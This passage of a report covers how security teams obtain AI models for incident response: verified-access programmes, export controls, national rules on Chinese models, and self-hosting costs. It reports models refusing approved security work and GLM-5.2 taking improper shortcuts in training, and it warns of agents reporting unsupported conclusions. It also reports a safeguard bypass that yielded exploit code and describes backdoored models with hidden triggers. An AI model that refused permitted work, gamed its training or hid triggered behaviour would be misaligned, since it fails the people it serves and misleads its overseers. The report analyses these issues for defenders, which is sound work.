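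These sums could help many organisations that can't afford the models, but they don't shorten the vetting. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI warns applicants that it guarantees neither eligibility nor a timeline. By September, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Subsidies also do little for an organisation with nobody to run the tools, so the training and technical support may matter more to a small water company than the credits.

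### Refusals after approval

Approved defenders can still face refusals. Anthropic warns members that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work. OpenAI says that system-level blocks and refusals by the model itself can both continue under Daybreak. Security researchers also told OpenAI about persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for approved users. In OpenAI's test, that model left more than four in ten requests uncompleted, which supports their reports.

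The providers reply that they are still refining their safeguards. The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% between two cyber models shows that OpenAI can reduce refusals a lot when it trains for that. It is unknown whether the providers have made similar progress on ordinary incident response.

Some refusals after approval are configuration mistakes. Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, a user who signs in with ChatGPT also has to turn it on before making a request. A change to a project's settings may not take effect for 15 minutes. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a recent model, software that leaves out the access setting gets the standard safeguards even if the organisation has approval for Red.

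If an organisation using Anthropic's Red Team Access through the Claude Console adds more people than its tier permits, every workspace loses that access until the number is back within the limit. A manager who adds the whole security team during an emergency could therefore cut off everyone's access.

A team can find most of these problems before an incident by running an old attack log through the exact account and software it would use during one. It should repeat the test when it changes models.

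### More valuable accounts

A stolen API key is worth more to an attacker if it belongs to a verified account, because it gives access to a model that refuses less than the one available with an ordinary key. An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted model days after its launch, according to VKTR. Staff with legitimate access could also misuse it.

The providers have responded by making approved accounts harder to steal and easier to monitor. OpenAI requires individuals to use hardware keys, and by default accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived API keys for Defense Access. The current seven-day limit would have cut the ShinyHunters affiliate's three weeks with a stolen key to one week at most.

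Short-lived keys reduce the damage from a theft, but a key that lasts a week still leaves plenty of time for an attack that takes three hours, so the provider also has to notice misuse quickly. This is harder with approved customers, because a penetration tester's normal requests resemble an attacker's. An approved team can make misuse easier to spot by keeping the access in a separate workspace and giving it only to the people who need it.

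Strict account security can also lock out honest users. If someone loses all their sign-in methods for an OpenAI account with the extra protection, they can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but then have to wait 48 hours. If they have also lost their recovery keys, they may never get the account back.

A defender can lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue approvals after a technical error in its verification process, apologised and asked those users to reapply. In the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one of them writes that they had been approved for more than a month, lost approval through the error and then failed the new check. Support staff told the user that they couldn't restore the earlier result. This is a single unverified account, but OpenAI's help page confirms the error and the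 rule that support can't override a verification decision. If that user had been relying on Daybreak for an investigation, they would have needed a second model that OpenAI didn't control.

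## How do national rules decide which models a defender may use?

A government can also cut off access to a model after its release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

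The order was an export control, one of four kinds of rule that can close a model to a defender:

- Export rules limit which people and countries a company may supply with the model.
- Each provider has a list of countries it serves, which can be stricter than the law.
- A defender's own government, employer or customers may ban models from certain countries.
- Data-protection and secrecy rules limit where the defender may send its logs, whichever model reads them.

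Self-hosting an open-weight model avoids the provider's country restrictions and makes the data rules easier to meet because the logs stay in-house. It doesn't help if a customer has banned the model itself.

### The order on Fable 5

In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, Freifeld reported.

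The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

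Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The order therefore covered a security analyst in Ohio on a work visa as well as a customer in Berlin. US citizens lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with access afterwards |
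|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for any foreign national's access | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | A set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | The same organisations |
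| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | The public (Fable 5) and approved partners (Mythos 5) |

The second letter gave priority to American defenders. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

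If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign intelligence services, because a US export order can't withdraw a Chinese company's model. Anthropic stood to gain from the result, but others had similar doubts. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four Members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and whether his department had judged all models by the same standard. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

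A cautious official could reply that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a more serious bypass could have given the public Mythos's full hacking ability. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually bypass most of a model's safeguards.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the regulation in the letter concerns users from specified countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from all countries.

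An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lifting the controls didn't settle whether the department had the power to impose them. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to other cloud-based security tools.

In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick said that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of conditions. Anthropic's published commitments include giving the government early access to new models and telling it about significant bypasses. Anthropic also added a stricter classifier in response to the order, so Fable probably refused defenders' requests more often once they had it back.

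Some companies may have depended on Fable without knowing it. An alert-triage agent set to use Anthropic's newest model could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, advises customers to find every tool that could call a restricted model, including through automatic fallbacks. Customers also need to know which foreign staff can reach such a model indirectly.

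### Countries that providers don't serve

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where customers may use their models, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. US sanctions explain some of these exclusions, but the US has no general embargo on China, so excluding it is largely the companies' own decision.

Access can depend on who owns a company as well as where it operates. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by businesses from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned manufacturer in Germany may therefore be unable to use Claude, even though its German competitors can.

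Open-weight models with unrestricted licences, such as GLM-5.2, avoid this problem. Future Chinese models may not, because China is considering limits on overseas access to its leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

### US rules on Chinese models

American companies openly use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a congressional investigation of three such companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based infrastructure to handle about 80,000 customer conversations a day. The parts of the investigators' report that Bot Mutiny reviewed contain no accusation that any of the three companies broke the law.

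Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what others may export to it. The listing doesn't by itself stop an American defender from downloading Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, but sending controlled technical information to the company's hosted service could require a licence.

The clearest US ban covers one developer, DeepSeek. In late July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The Associated Press story *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. A security vendor that sells to these agencies therefore has to know which models were used to develop its product.

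Contractors also have to check a new clause on AI from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft because it might exclude open-source AI. The GSA then changed some of the draft in response to comments. A contractor should check the final wording in its own contract before relying on any open-weight model.

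The broadest proposal came on 20 November from two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. Their report for the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) contains 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), one would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Others would have the government test Chinese models systematically and create an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product.

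Moolenaar had also sponsored the No Adversarial AI Act with a Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. According to PYMNTS, the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or running models from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Hidden behaviour, dependence and removal

The chairmen warn that Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. This is possible for any model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could hide such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that a Chinese developer has done so.

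Self-hosting removes some of the security concerns. DHS banned DeepSeek partly because its servers are in China and Chinese authorities might be able to access sensitive US data. Neither concern applies to a copy running on a defender's own machine with no internet connection.

But the model could still give a wrong answer. A model with a hidden bias might overlook signs of one country's hackers, and an intruder who knew the trigger for that bias could put it in a file name. Testing the model on old incidents might not reveal the bias, because the trigger might not appear in them. A more useful check would be to have another developer's model read the same evidence and to investigate wherever the two disagree.

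The argument about dependence is that Chinese developers are selling below cost with state support, and could raise prices or tighten terms once customers rely on them. According to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A responder who has downloaded a model under a permissive licence is fairly well protected, because the developer can't remotely delete the copy. But the responder might not get the next version, and the old one becomes less useful as attackers improve.

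Relying on a hosted American model can be riskier than running a downloaded Chinese one. Fable's customers lost access to it without notice in June, while anyone running a downloaded Chinese model could keep using it.

The chairmen's third concern is the cost of removing the models later. They mainly compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American phone companies kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models could be harder to remove because people can copy them, rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from.

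This is a good argument against putting an unlabelled model into a widely used product. The argument is weaker for a responder who keeps the model on a few known machines and can delete it. Replacing the model could take weeks, because the team would have to test another one and perhaps rewrite some tools, but they wouldn't have to search the whole company for hidden copies.

The chairmen also describe an attack on South Korean banks in September and October in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence that open-weight models help attackers, but it has little bearing on whether defenders should use them, since banning defenders from using them wouldn't have stopped it.

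Defenders' best reply is that there are few comparable American models. The chairmen largely agree, and found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. They also report that a US government standards agency identified Z.ai's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. If the government banned Chinese models before a good American one was available, contractors would lose some of their best options when a hosted model refuses.

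### Governments that want their own models

Garbarino and Moolenaar therefore also want the government to support an American open-weight initiative. Before their report, senior House Republicans had urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

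Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money up front. If he is right, warnings won't be enough, and domestic models will also have to compete on price.

The Chinese government also supports its own developers. The chairmen write that the State Council, China's cabinet, has directed developers to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This account comes from a rival government, but China did criticise the DeepSeek ban. If China restricted overseas access to its leading models, Chinese defenders could use tools that others couldn't.

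A domestic model has advantages for national defence. A government can inspect how the developer works, and it can use the model with secret evidence that it would never send abroad. Foreign governments also have less power to withdraw the model.

But buying from a domestic company doesn't guarantee access. Under the June order, American defenders lost an American model because their own government acted against it. A government that wants to be sure of having a model during a crisis needs a copy on machines it controls. Using a foreign open-weight model is much cheaper than training its own, but the government has to accept the risk of hidden behaviour.

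### Three defenders, one intrusion

Suppose three fictional organisations face the same intrusion. Someone has stolen an administrator's access key, and the logs contain encoded commands that the responders need to decode. The main rules the organisations face are those of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted | No one |
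| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force | US federal civilian agencies |
| GSA clause on AI | In force | Contractors with the clause in their contracts |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Law | Organisations handling personal data in the EU, and some outside it |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | Would apply to US federal agencies |
| Ban on Chinese models in contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by two committee chairmen | Would apply to contractors and infrastructure operators |
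| Lists of supported countries | Company policy | Each provider's customers |

The first organisation is a US federal contractor that runs a system for a civilian agency. It can use hosted American models if its contract allows the logs to leave its network. Permission often depends on the service as well as the model. For example, a Defense Department contractor putting certain controlled information in a cloud service has to choose one that meets the government's FedRAMP Moderate security standard or its equivalent, so an ordinary chatbot subscription may not qualify.

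The contractor also has to be careful about relying on Claude. Freifeld reported in June that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year after a dispute about military uses of its models. The contractor should find out whether the blacklisting still affects its contracts.

The contractor can't use DeepSeek on the agency's system because of the DHS order. The order doesn't name Kimi or GLM, so whether the contractor may self-host them depends on the contract and the agency's own rules. The chairmen's proposal would rule out all three. An American open-weight model such as Google's Gemma is the safest choice legally, although it may be less capable.

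The second organisation is a hospital in the European Union. American providers serve its country, and no general EU law bans Chinese open-weight models. Its main obstacle is the GDPR, because the logs contain staff names and network addresses, and the stolen files may contain health records, which get extra protection.

Under the GDPR, network security is a legitimate reason for using personal data, so the hospital can send this evidence to a model if it uses no more data than it needs. The hospital also needs a contract that limits what the provider does with the data, and a legal basis for any transfer outside Europe. Some countries add their own rules. In France, for example, a company that stores patients' health data for a hospital needs a special certification.

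Before an intrusion, the hospital should settle these questions, including how long the provider keeps its data. Axios reported in September that Anthropic had introduced new privacy safeguards for business users, so the retention terms from June may be out of date.

It could also replace each patient's name with a code before sending the logs, using the same code every time so that the model can still connect the records. This won't catch names inside the intruder's encoded text, which nobody can read until the model has decoded it.

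Sending the logs to a hosted service in China would be much harder to justify. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Running DeepSeek's weights inside the hospital avoids that transfer, so the hospital can probably use a Chinese open-weight model more easily than the American contractor can.

The third organisation is a delivery company in a country that OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve. The companies' own policies exclude it from both ordinary accounts and verified-access programmes, even if it can prove its identity. Borrowing a foreign partner's account would break the provider's terms.

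A defender can use a hosted Chinese model if its country's laws allow the logs to go to China. It can also download open-weight models from Chinese, European or American developers, subject to their licences and any sanctions. US export rules generally don't cover software that a developer has published for anyone to download.

| Models | US contractor | EU hospital | Company in an unserved country |
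|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted American | Open if the contract allows the service | Open with the right data agreements | Closed by provider policy |
| Hosted Chinese | Usually closed by contract and secrecy rules | Very difficult under the GDPR | Open if local law allows |
| Self-hosted Chinese | DeepSeek closed by the DHS order; others depend on the contract | Open | Open |
| Self-hosted American or European | Usually open; check the AI clause | Open | Usually open, unless a licence or sanctions forbid it |

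If the intrusion had happened on 13 June, none of the three could have used Fable 5. The contractor and the hospital could still have sent their logs to Claude Opus 4.8, and all three could have used a model they had already downloaded.

In December, the contractor and the hospital have several legal options but may need approval from lawyers or customers before using them. The delivery company needs fewer approvals but has fewer good models available. If it wants a highly capable one, it will probably choose a Chinese model, adding to the international dependence on Chinese AI that the House chairmen are trying to prevent.

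## What does it take to run a model of one's own for incident response?

All three organisations could legally run at least one downloaded model on their own machines, but they also need suitable hardware, people who can operate it, and preparation before the intrusion.

When a team hosts its own model, no provider can block its requests, and the evidence stays on machines the team controls. Confidentiality matters more in incident response than in most uses of AI because an attack log can contain working passwords, personal data about staff or customers, and details of unfixed flaws.

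Self-hosting doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training. The open-weight Llama 3.3 refused some of the student defenders' prompts in Scale AI's study. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face switched to, seems to refuse far less.

A model also can't reconstruct commands that no system recorded, or make up for an alert that didn't wake anyone. Hugging Face had GLM-5.2 running but still brought in outside forensic specialists, and its staff had to rebuild the compromised servers.

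### How much memory do the parameters need?

GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters. The memory they take up depends on how precisely the team stores each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

That gives 372 GB at 4 bits, 744 GB at 8 bits and 1,488 GB at 16 bits. Real files differ from these figures. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts 753 billion parameters in the published files, and 4-bit versions usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Nvidia's 4-bit version takes about 465 GB, according to *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models.

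The model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it faster. But the next token may need different ones, so all the parameters have to be in memory.

Large models run on GPUs, specialised chips with their own fast memory, and a typical server has eight. Eight Nvidia H200s have 1,128 GB in total, so the 8-bit version fits with more than 370 GB left over. The text the model processes also has to fit in that remaining memory.

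### The key-value cache

It would be slow to process all the earlier text again for each new token a model writes, so the software stores two sets of numbers for each token in each layer of the network. The key helps the model judge how relevant the token is, and the value carries the information to pass on. Together these numbers form the key-value cache, which grows with every token in the input and with every request the server handles at once:

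cache in bytes = layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number × tokens × simultaneous requests

GLM-5.2 has 78 layers and compresses each token's key and value into 576 numbers per layer. At 8 bits per number, a token needs about 45 KB of memory and a full window of 1,048,576 tokens needs about 47 GB, or twice that at 16 bits. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on an earlier model in the family, compares this compression with a common scheme that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At 8 bits, that scheme would need about 167 GB for a full window.

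Lee, Ha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Decode Context Parallelism with vLLM for Long Context Workloads* that the standard way of running such models can't divide this kind of cache, so it copies the whole cache onto every GPU. Each of the H200 server's eight GPUs therefore needs 47 GB free after storing its share of the parameters. If the GPUs could share the cache, it would fit easily into the server's spare memory.

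| Server | Parameters stored at | Memory per GPU | Parameters per GPU | Left per GPU | Full windows that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 4 bits | 80 GB | 46 GB | 34 GB | 0 |
| 8 H200s | 8 bits | 141 GB | 94 GB | 47 GB | 0 |
| 8 H200s | 4 bits | 141 GB | 46 GB | 95 GB | 1 |
| 8 B200s | 8 bits | 180 GB | 94 GB | 86 GB | 1 |

In the second row, the cache exceeds the available memory by less than a gigabyte, even before counting the memory the software uses. Sparse attention also needs an index of earlier tokens, which adds a few gigabytes per window and leaves no room for a second window in the third row.

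Published set-ups roughly match these calculations. vLLM's guide describes one that fits the full window on eight B200s with an 8-bit cache. The cloud company Vultr ran the earlier GLM-5 on the same GPUs and had cache room for only 691,392 tokens. That is about 100 KB per token, which suggests a 16-bit cache.

A server with room for one full window can serve one analyst who fills it, or four agents with about 250,000 tokens each. On eight of AMD's larger MI325X chips, vLLM reported space for 1,564,016 tokens, or about three requests of half a million. So a team that wants to run several agents in parallel will usually have to give each a smaller window than the model accepts.

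Newer software eases this limit by giving each GPU a different stretch of the text. Lee and colleagues tested the method on eight B200s with Kimi K2.6, another large open-weight model. The standard set-up ran out of memory at 64 simultaneous requests, while the new one handled 512 with 18% of its cache space free. The new set-up also produced more than three times as much text per second. Half of the test requests were under about 67,000 tokens, so the result is better evidence for handling many medium-sized requests than for handling several very long ones.

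SGLang, another program for running models, now supports the method for GLM-5.2, though every GPU still needs a full copy of the sparse-attention index. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* warns that the full context window doesn't work "out of the box". Its ready-made configurations support up to 500,000 tokens on B200s and 250,000 on H200s.

### What would it cost?

Renting a B200 cost about $9.52 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In October, the older H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in a sample of advertised prices, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table uses these prices and leaves out storage, staff and tax.

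| Model and GPUs | Largest window | Per hour | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, 8 B200s | about 1,000,000 | $76 | $12,800 | $667,000 |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, 8 H100s | about 400,000 | $22–28 | $3,700–4,700 | $192,000–247,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B, 1 H100 | up to 262,144 | $2.74–3.53 | $460–590 | $24,000–31,000 |

The context window in the second row comes from Phala's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, the download page for a 4-bit version made by a cloud company. A team that can manage with 400,000 tokens pays roughly a third as much as one that wants a million. The smaller window is probably better value for most investigations, because searching and dividing a log can work well.

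Phala's *Running GLM-5.2 1M Context on a Single 8×H200 Node* (2026) found little sign that compression made the model worse. The 4-bit version scored 90.9 on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 91.2 for the original, and found all three facts planted in about 983,000 tokens of text. Three is a small sample, though, and the retrieval test didn't involve linking records.

Self-hosting is expensive when a team has only a small amount of text to read. Z.ai's own hosted service charges $1.40 per million input tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so reading the 2.6-million-token attack log estimated earlier would cost less than $4. Eight B200s cost about $1,830 a day. They would have to read 1.3 billion tokens a day to match the hosted price, and more if the hosted discount for repeated text is included. The 100-step agent run priced earlier would read only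 90 million. A team that self-hosts for an occasional investigation is paying for control and confidentiality.

Renting GPUs only during an incident avoids most of the yearly cost, but they have to be available that day. The team also needs a copy of the model close to the rented machines. Downloading 755 GB takes about an hour and 40 minutes at a gigabit per second, and 17 hours at 100 megabits per second.

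### What can smaller models do?

A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open-weight model, would be enough to analyse an attack like the one it described. Another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop-sized Spark machines could run GLM-5.2. With 128 GB of memory each, the machines could together hold a 4-bit version, though it would probably run slowly. Neither commenter reported any test results.

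Elsewhere, a small model did well in Tsegai and colleagues' alert-triage system, but another did badly in Guo and Farooque's experiment. The difference may have come as much from the surrounding software as from the models. A small model is a reasonable choice for extracting addresses, explaining an ordinary command or writing a search query, because a person can check the result quickly. Decoding an unfamiliar encryption scheme is much harder, so a team should test a small model on that task before relying on it.

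Models of the same ability are also getting smaller. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, and Vultr describes it as the better model. NVIDIA describes how to run a 4-bit version on four B200s, which would cost about $38 an hour. If security tests confirm Vultr's description, the first row of the cost table is out of date for a team choosing a model today.

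### Four ways to arrange it

Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. Talos also says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, although Hugging Face never published the length of any delay. Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so Talos has some interest in persuading companies to build more of their own systems.

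Talos argues that a security team should have the final say over what its AI may do, and describes four arrangements that would give the team more control.

| Arrangement | Where the evidence goes | Who can still block a request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private infrastructure | Stays with the organisation, or on a private cloud server | Only the model itself | High initial cost and scarce expertise |
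| Rented capacity for a model of the team's choice | The hosting company | The model, or the host if it adds filters | Dedicated machines may be unavailable |
| Hosted model with a self-hosted fallback | The hosted provider first, then the fallback | The fallback model | Two systems that may interpret a request differently |
| Model shared by an industry group | The group's servers | The model, or the group's own rules | Governance, and many members needing it at once |

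Private infrastructure gives the most control, but Talos warns that buying GPUs can take months, and most security teams have nobody who knows how to run them. Rented capacity avoids both problems but puts the evidence on the hosting company's machines, so the contract should cover who can see it and when the company deletes it. Talos also warns that moving to shared machines when dedicated ones run out can bring back the filters and the data-sharing concerns.

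In the third arrangement, a program checks the hosted model's replies and sends refused requests to the team's own model. Talos says this guarantees a response with little initial investment. But the evidence in a refused request has already left the organisation. A company that can't let attack logs leave its network therefore has to choose the model before sending anything, for example by giving all raw logs to its own model and using the hosted one for general questions.

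The program may also miss a refusal phrased as a vague answer. Provider safeguards react to attack material, so the fallback will receive a large share of the hardest requests. Talos imagines a smaller model as the fallback, which could leave the weaker model with the most important part of the investigation.

The shared model is Talos's most speculative idea. Industry groups already exchange warnings about attackers, and could also pay for a model together. If 50 hospitals shared eight B200s, each would pay about $13,300 a year, less than it costs to rent one H100 for a year. The plan works well if members have incidents at different times. If one attack hit ten of them on the same day, each could have only about 100,000 tokens in use at once under the standard set-up. Members would also have to trust the group with evidence of their own failures.

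### Preparing before an incident

The team should first choose a model that its contracts and local law allow, then vet the exact files it will use. Documentation can be incomplete. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*, a summary of the Z.ai model of the same name, lists the size of the training data and how Z.ai collected it as undisclosed. A compressed version from another company, such as Phala's, needs its own check because that company has changed the files.

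The team should also vet the software around the model. Vultr's instructions for GLM-5 and Phala's for GLM-5.2 both use a setting that lets code supplied with a model run on the server. The intrusion at Hugging Face began partly through a similar feature, which loaded a dataset by running code from the dataset's author. On a machine that will hold incident evidence, the team should turn the setting off if the model works without it. If the model needs the setting, the team should read the code before running it.

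Next, the team can test the model on past incidents with known outcomes. Talos recommends that security leaders start by auditing their refusal rate. That rate is useful, but it can mislead unless the team also records how many answers were right. Suppose a hosted model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 4 of the other 80 wrong, while a self-hosted model refuses only one but gets about 20 of the other 99 wrong.

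| Set-up | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 20 | 76 | 4 |
| Self-hosted model | 1 | 79 | 20 |
| Hosted model, with its 20 refused questions sent to the self-hosted one | 0 | 92 | 8 |

The self-hosted model refuses far fewer questions and gives three more right answers, but it also gives five times as many wrong ones, and each wrong answer may send a responder to the wrong machine. The combination does best, although the third row optimistically assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others.

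The team should keep the model on a separate machine with no open internet connection and with logins that don't depend on the company's main user directory. Otherwise an intruder with administrator rights could read the investigation as it happens or change its results. The model's tools should be read-only and work on copies of the evidence.

The machine also has to record who asked what, which tools the model used and what came back. It should send these records to another server, where someone who takes over the first machine can't delete them. The records will contain passwords from the evidence, so the team has to restrict who can read them and decide when to destroy them.

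The last step is to rehearse switching to the backup model, preferably on a weekend. The team should time the rehearsal from a refusal by the usual model to a correct answer from the backup. This will show whether the person on call can start the server and approve the rental bill, and whether the backup can use the notes from the first half of an investigation. The team should repeat the rehearsal after any major update, since a new version of the software may not run the old files.

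### A powerful model with nobody watching

Barry found that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. This may matter little for reading logs, but a team that moves everything to its own model to avoid a few refusals would be using a weaker model for all its other work too.

Mistakes are more dangerous when people are tired and need an answer. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 took improper shortcuts in training, such as fetching reference solutions from the internet, more often than its predecessor. Z.ai added a filter to block them. An investigation has no reference solution to fetch, but an agent could still produce a neat timeline without reading all the evidence. The worst errors are false reassurances, such as a report that the intruder reached no other machines, because they lead the team to stop looking. A second person should check any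 such conclusion against the original records before the team acts on it.

Self-hosting also means no provider is looking for misuse. An employee could use the security team's model to plan an attack, and only the organisation's own records would reveal it. An intruder who reached the machine would gain more from the stored evidence, the search tools and free use of expensive GPUs inside the victim's network than from copying GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Switching the server off between incidents and rehearsals reduces this risk and saves money.

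Some teams may want a version of GLM-5.2 modified to refuse even less. The original probably refuses log and malware analysis too rarely to justify switching, and files altered by an unknown person are harder to trust.

### Who can afford this?

For a bank with its own security operations centre, using eight B200s for a week is a minor expense. The trailing-edge organisations in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* often lack much cheaper protections. The paper cites a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year. A company that does none of these would gain more from adopting them than from keeping a model on standby.

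The paper attributes this neglect to leaders who seem to expect no attack, or little damage from one, and who tend to raise spending sharply only after an attack succeeds. Such companies are also unlikely to buy a standby model, because it is useful only in an event their leaders don't expect.

A more realistic option for these companies is a contract with an incident response firm that already runs its own model and can spread the cost over many clients. Before signing, a company should ask where its logs will go, what the firm does when a hosted model refuses, and how quickly someone will start work on a Saturday. A model shared by an industry group could serve the same purpose, if such groups come to exist.

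Renting one GPU for a small model costs about $66 a day, which even the 30-person company that makes booking software for dentists could afford. But on the morning of the intrusion, the company's only administrator is already busy disconnecting the server and replacing everyone's passwords, and has little time to set up a model.
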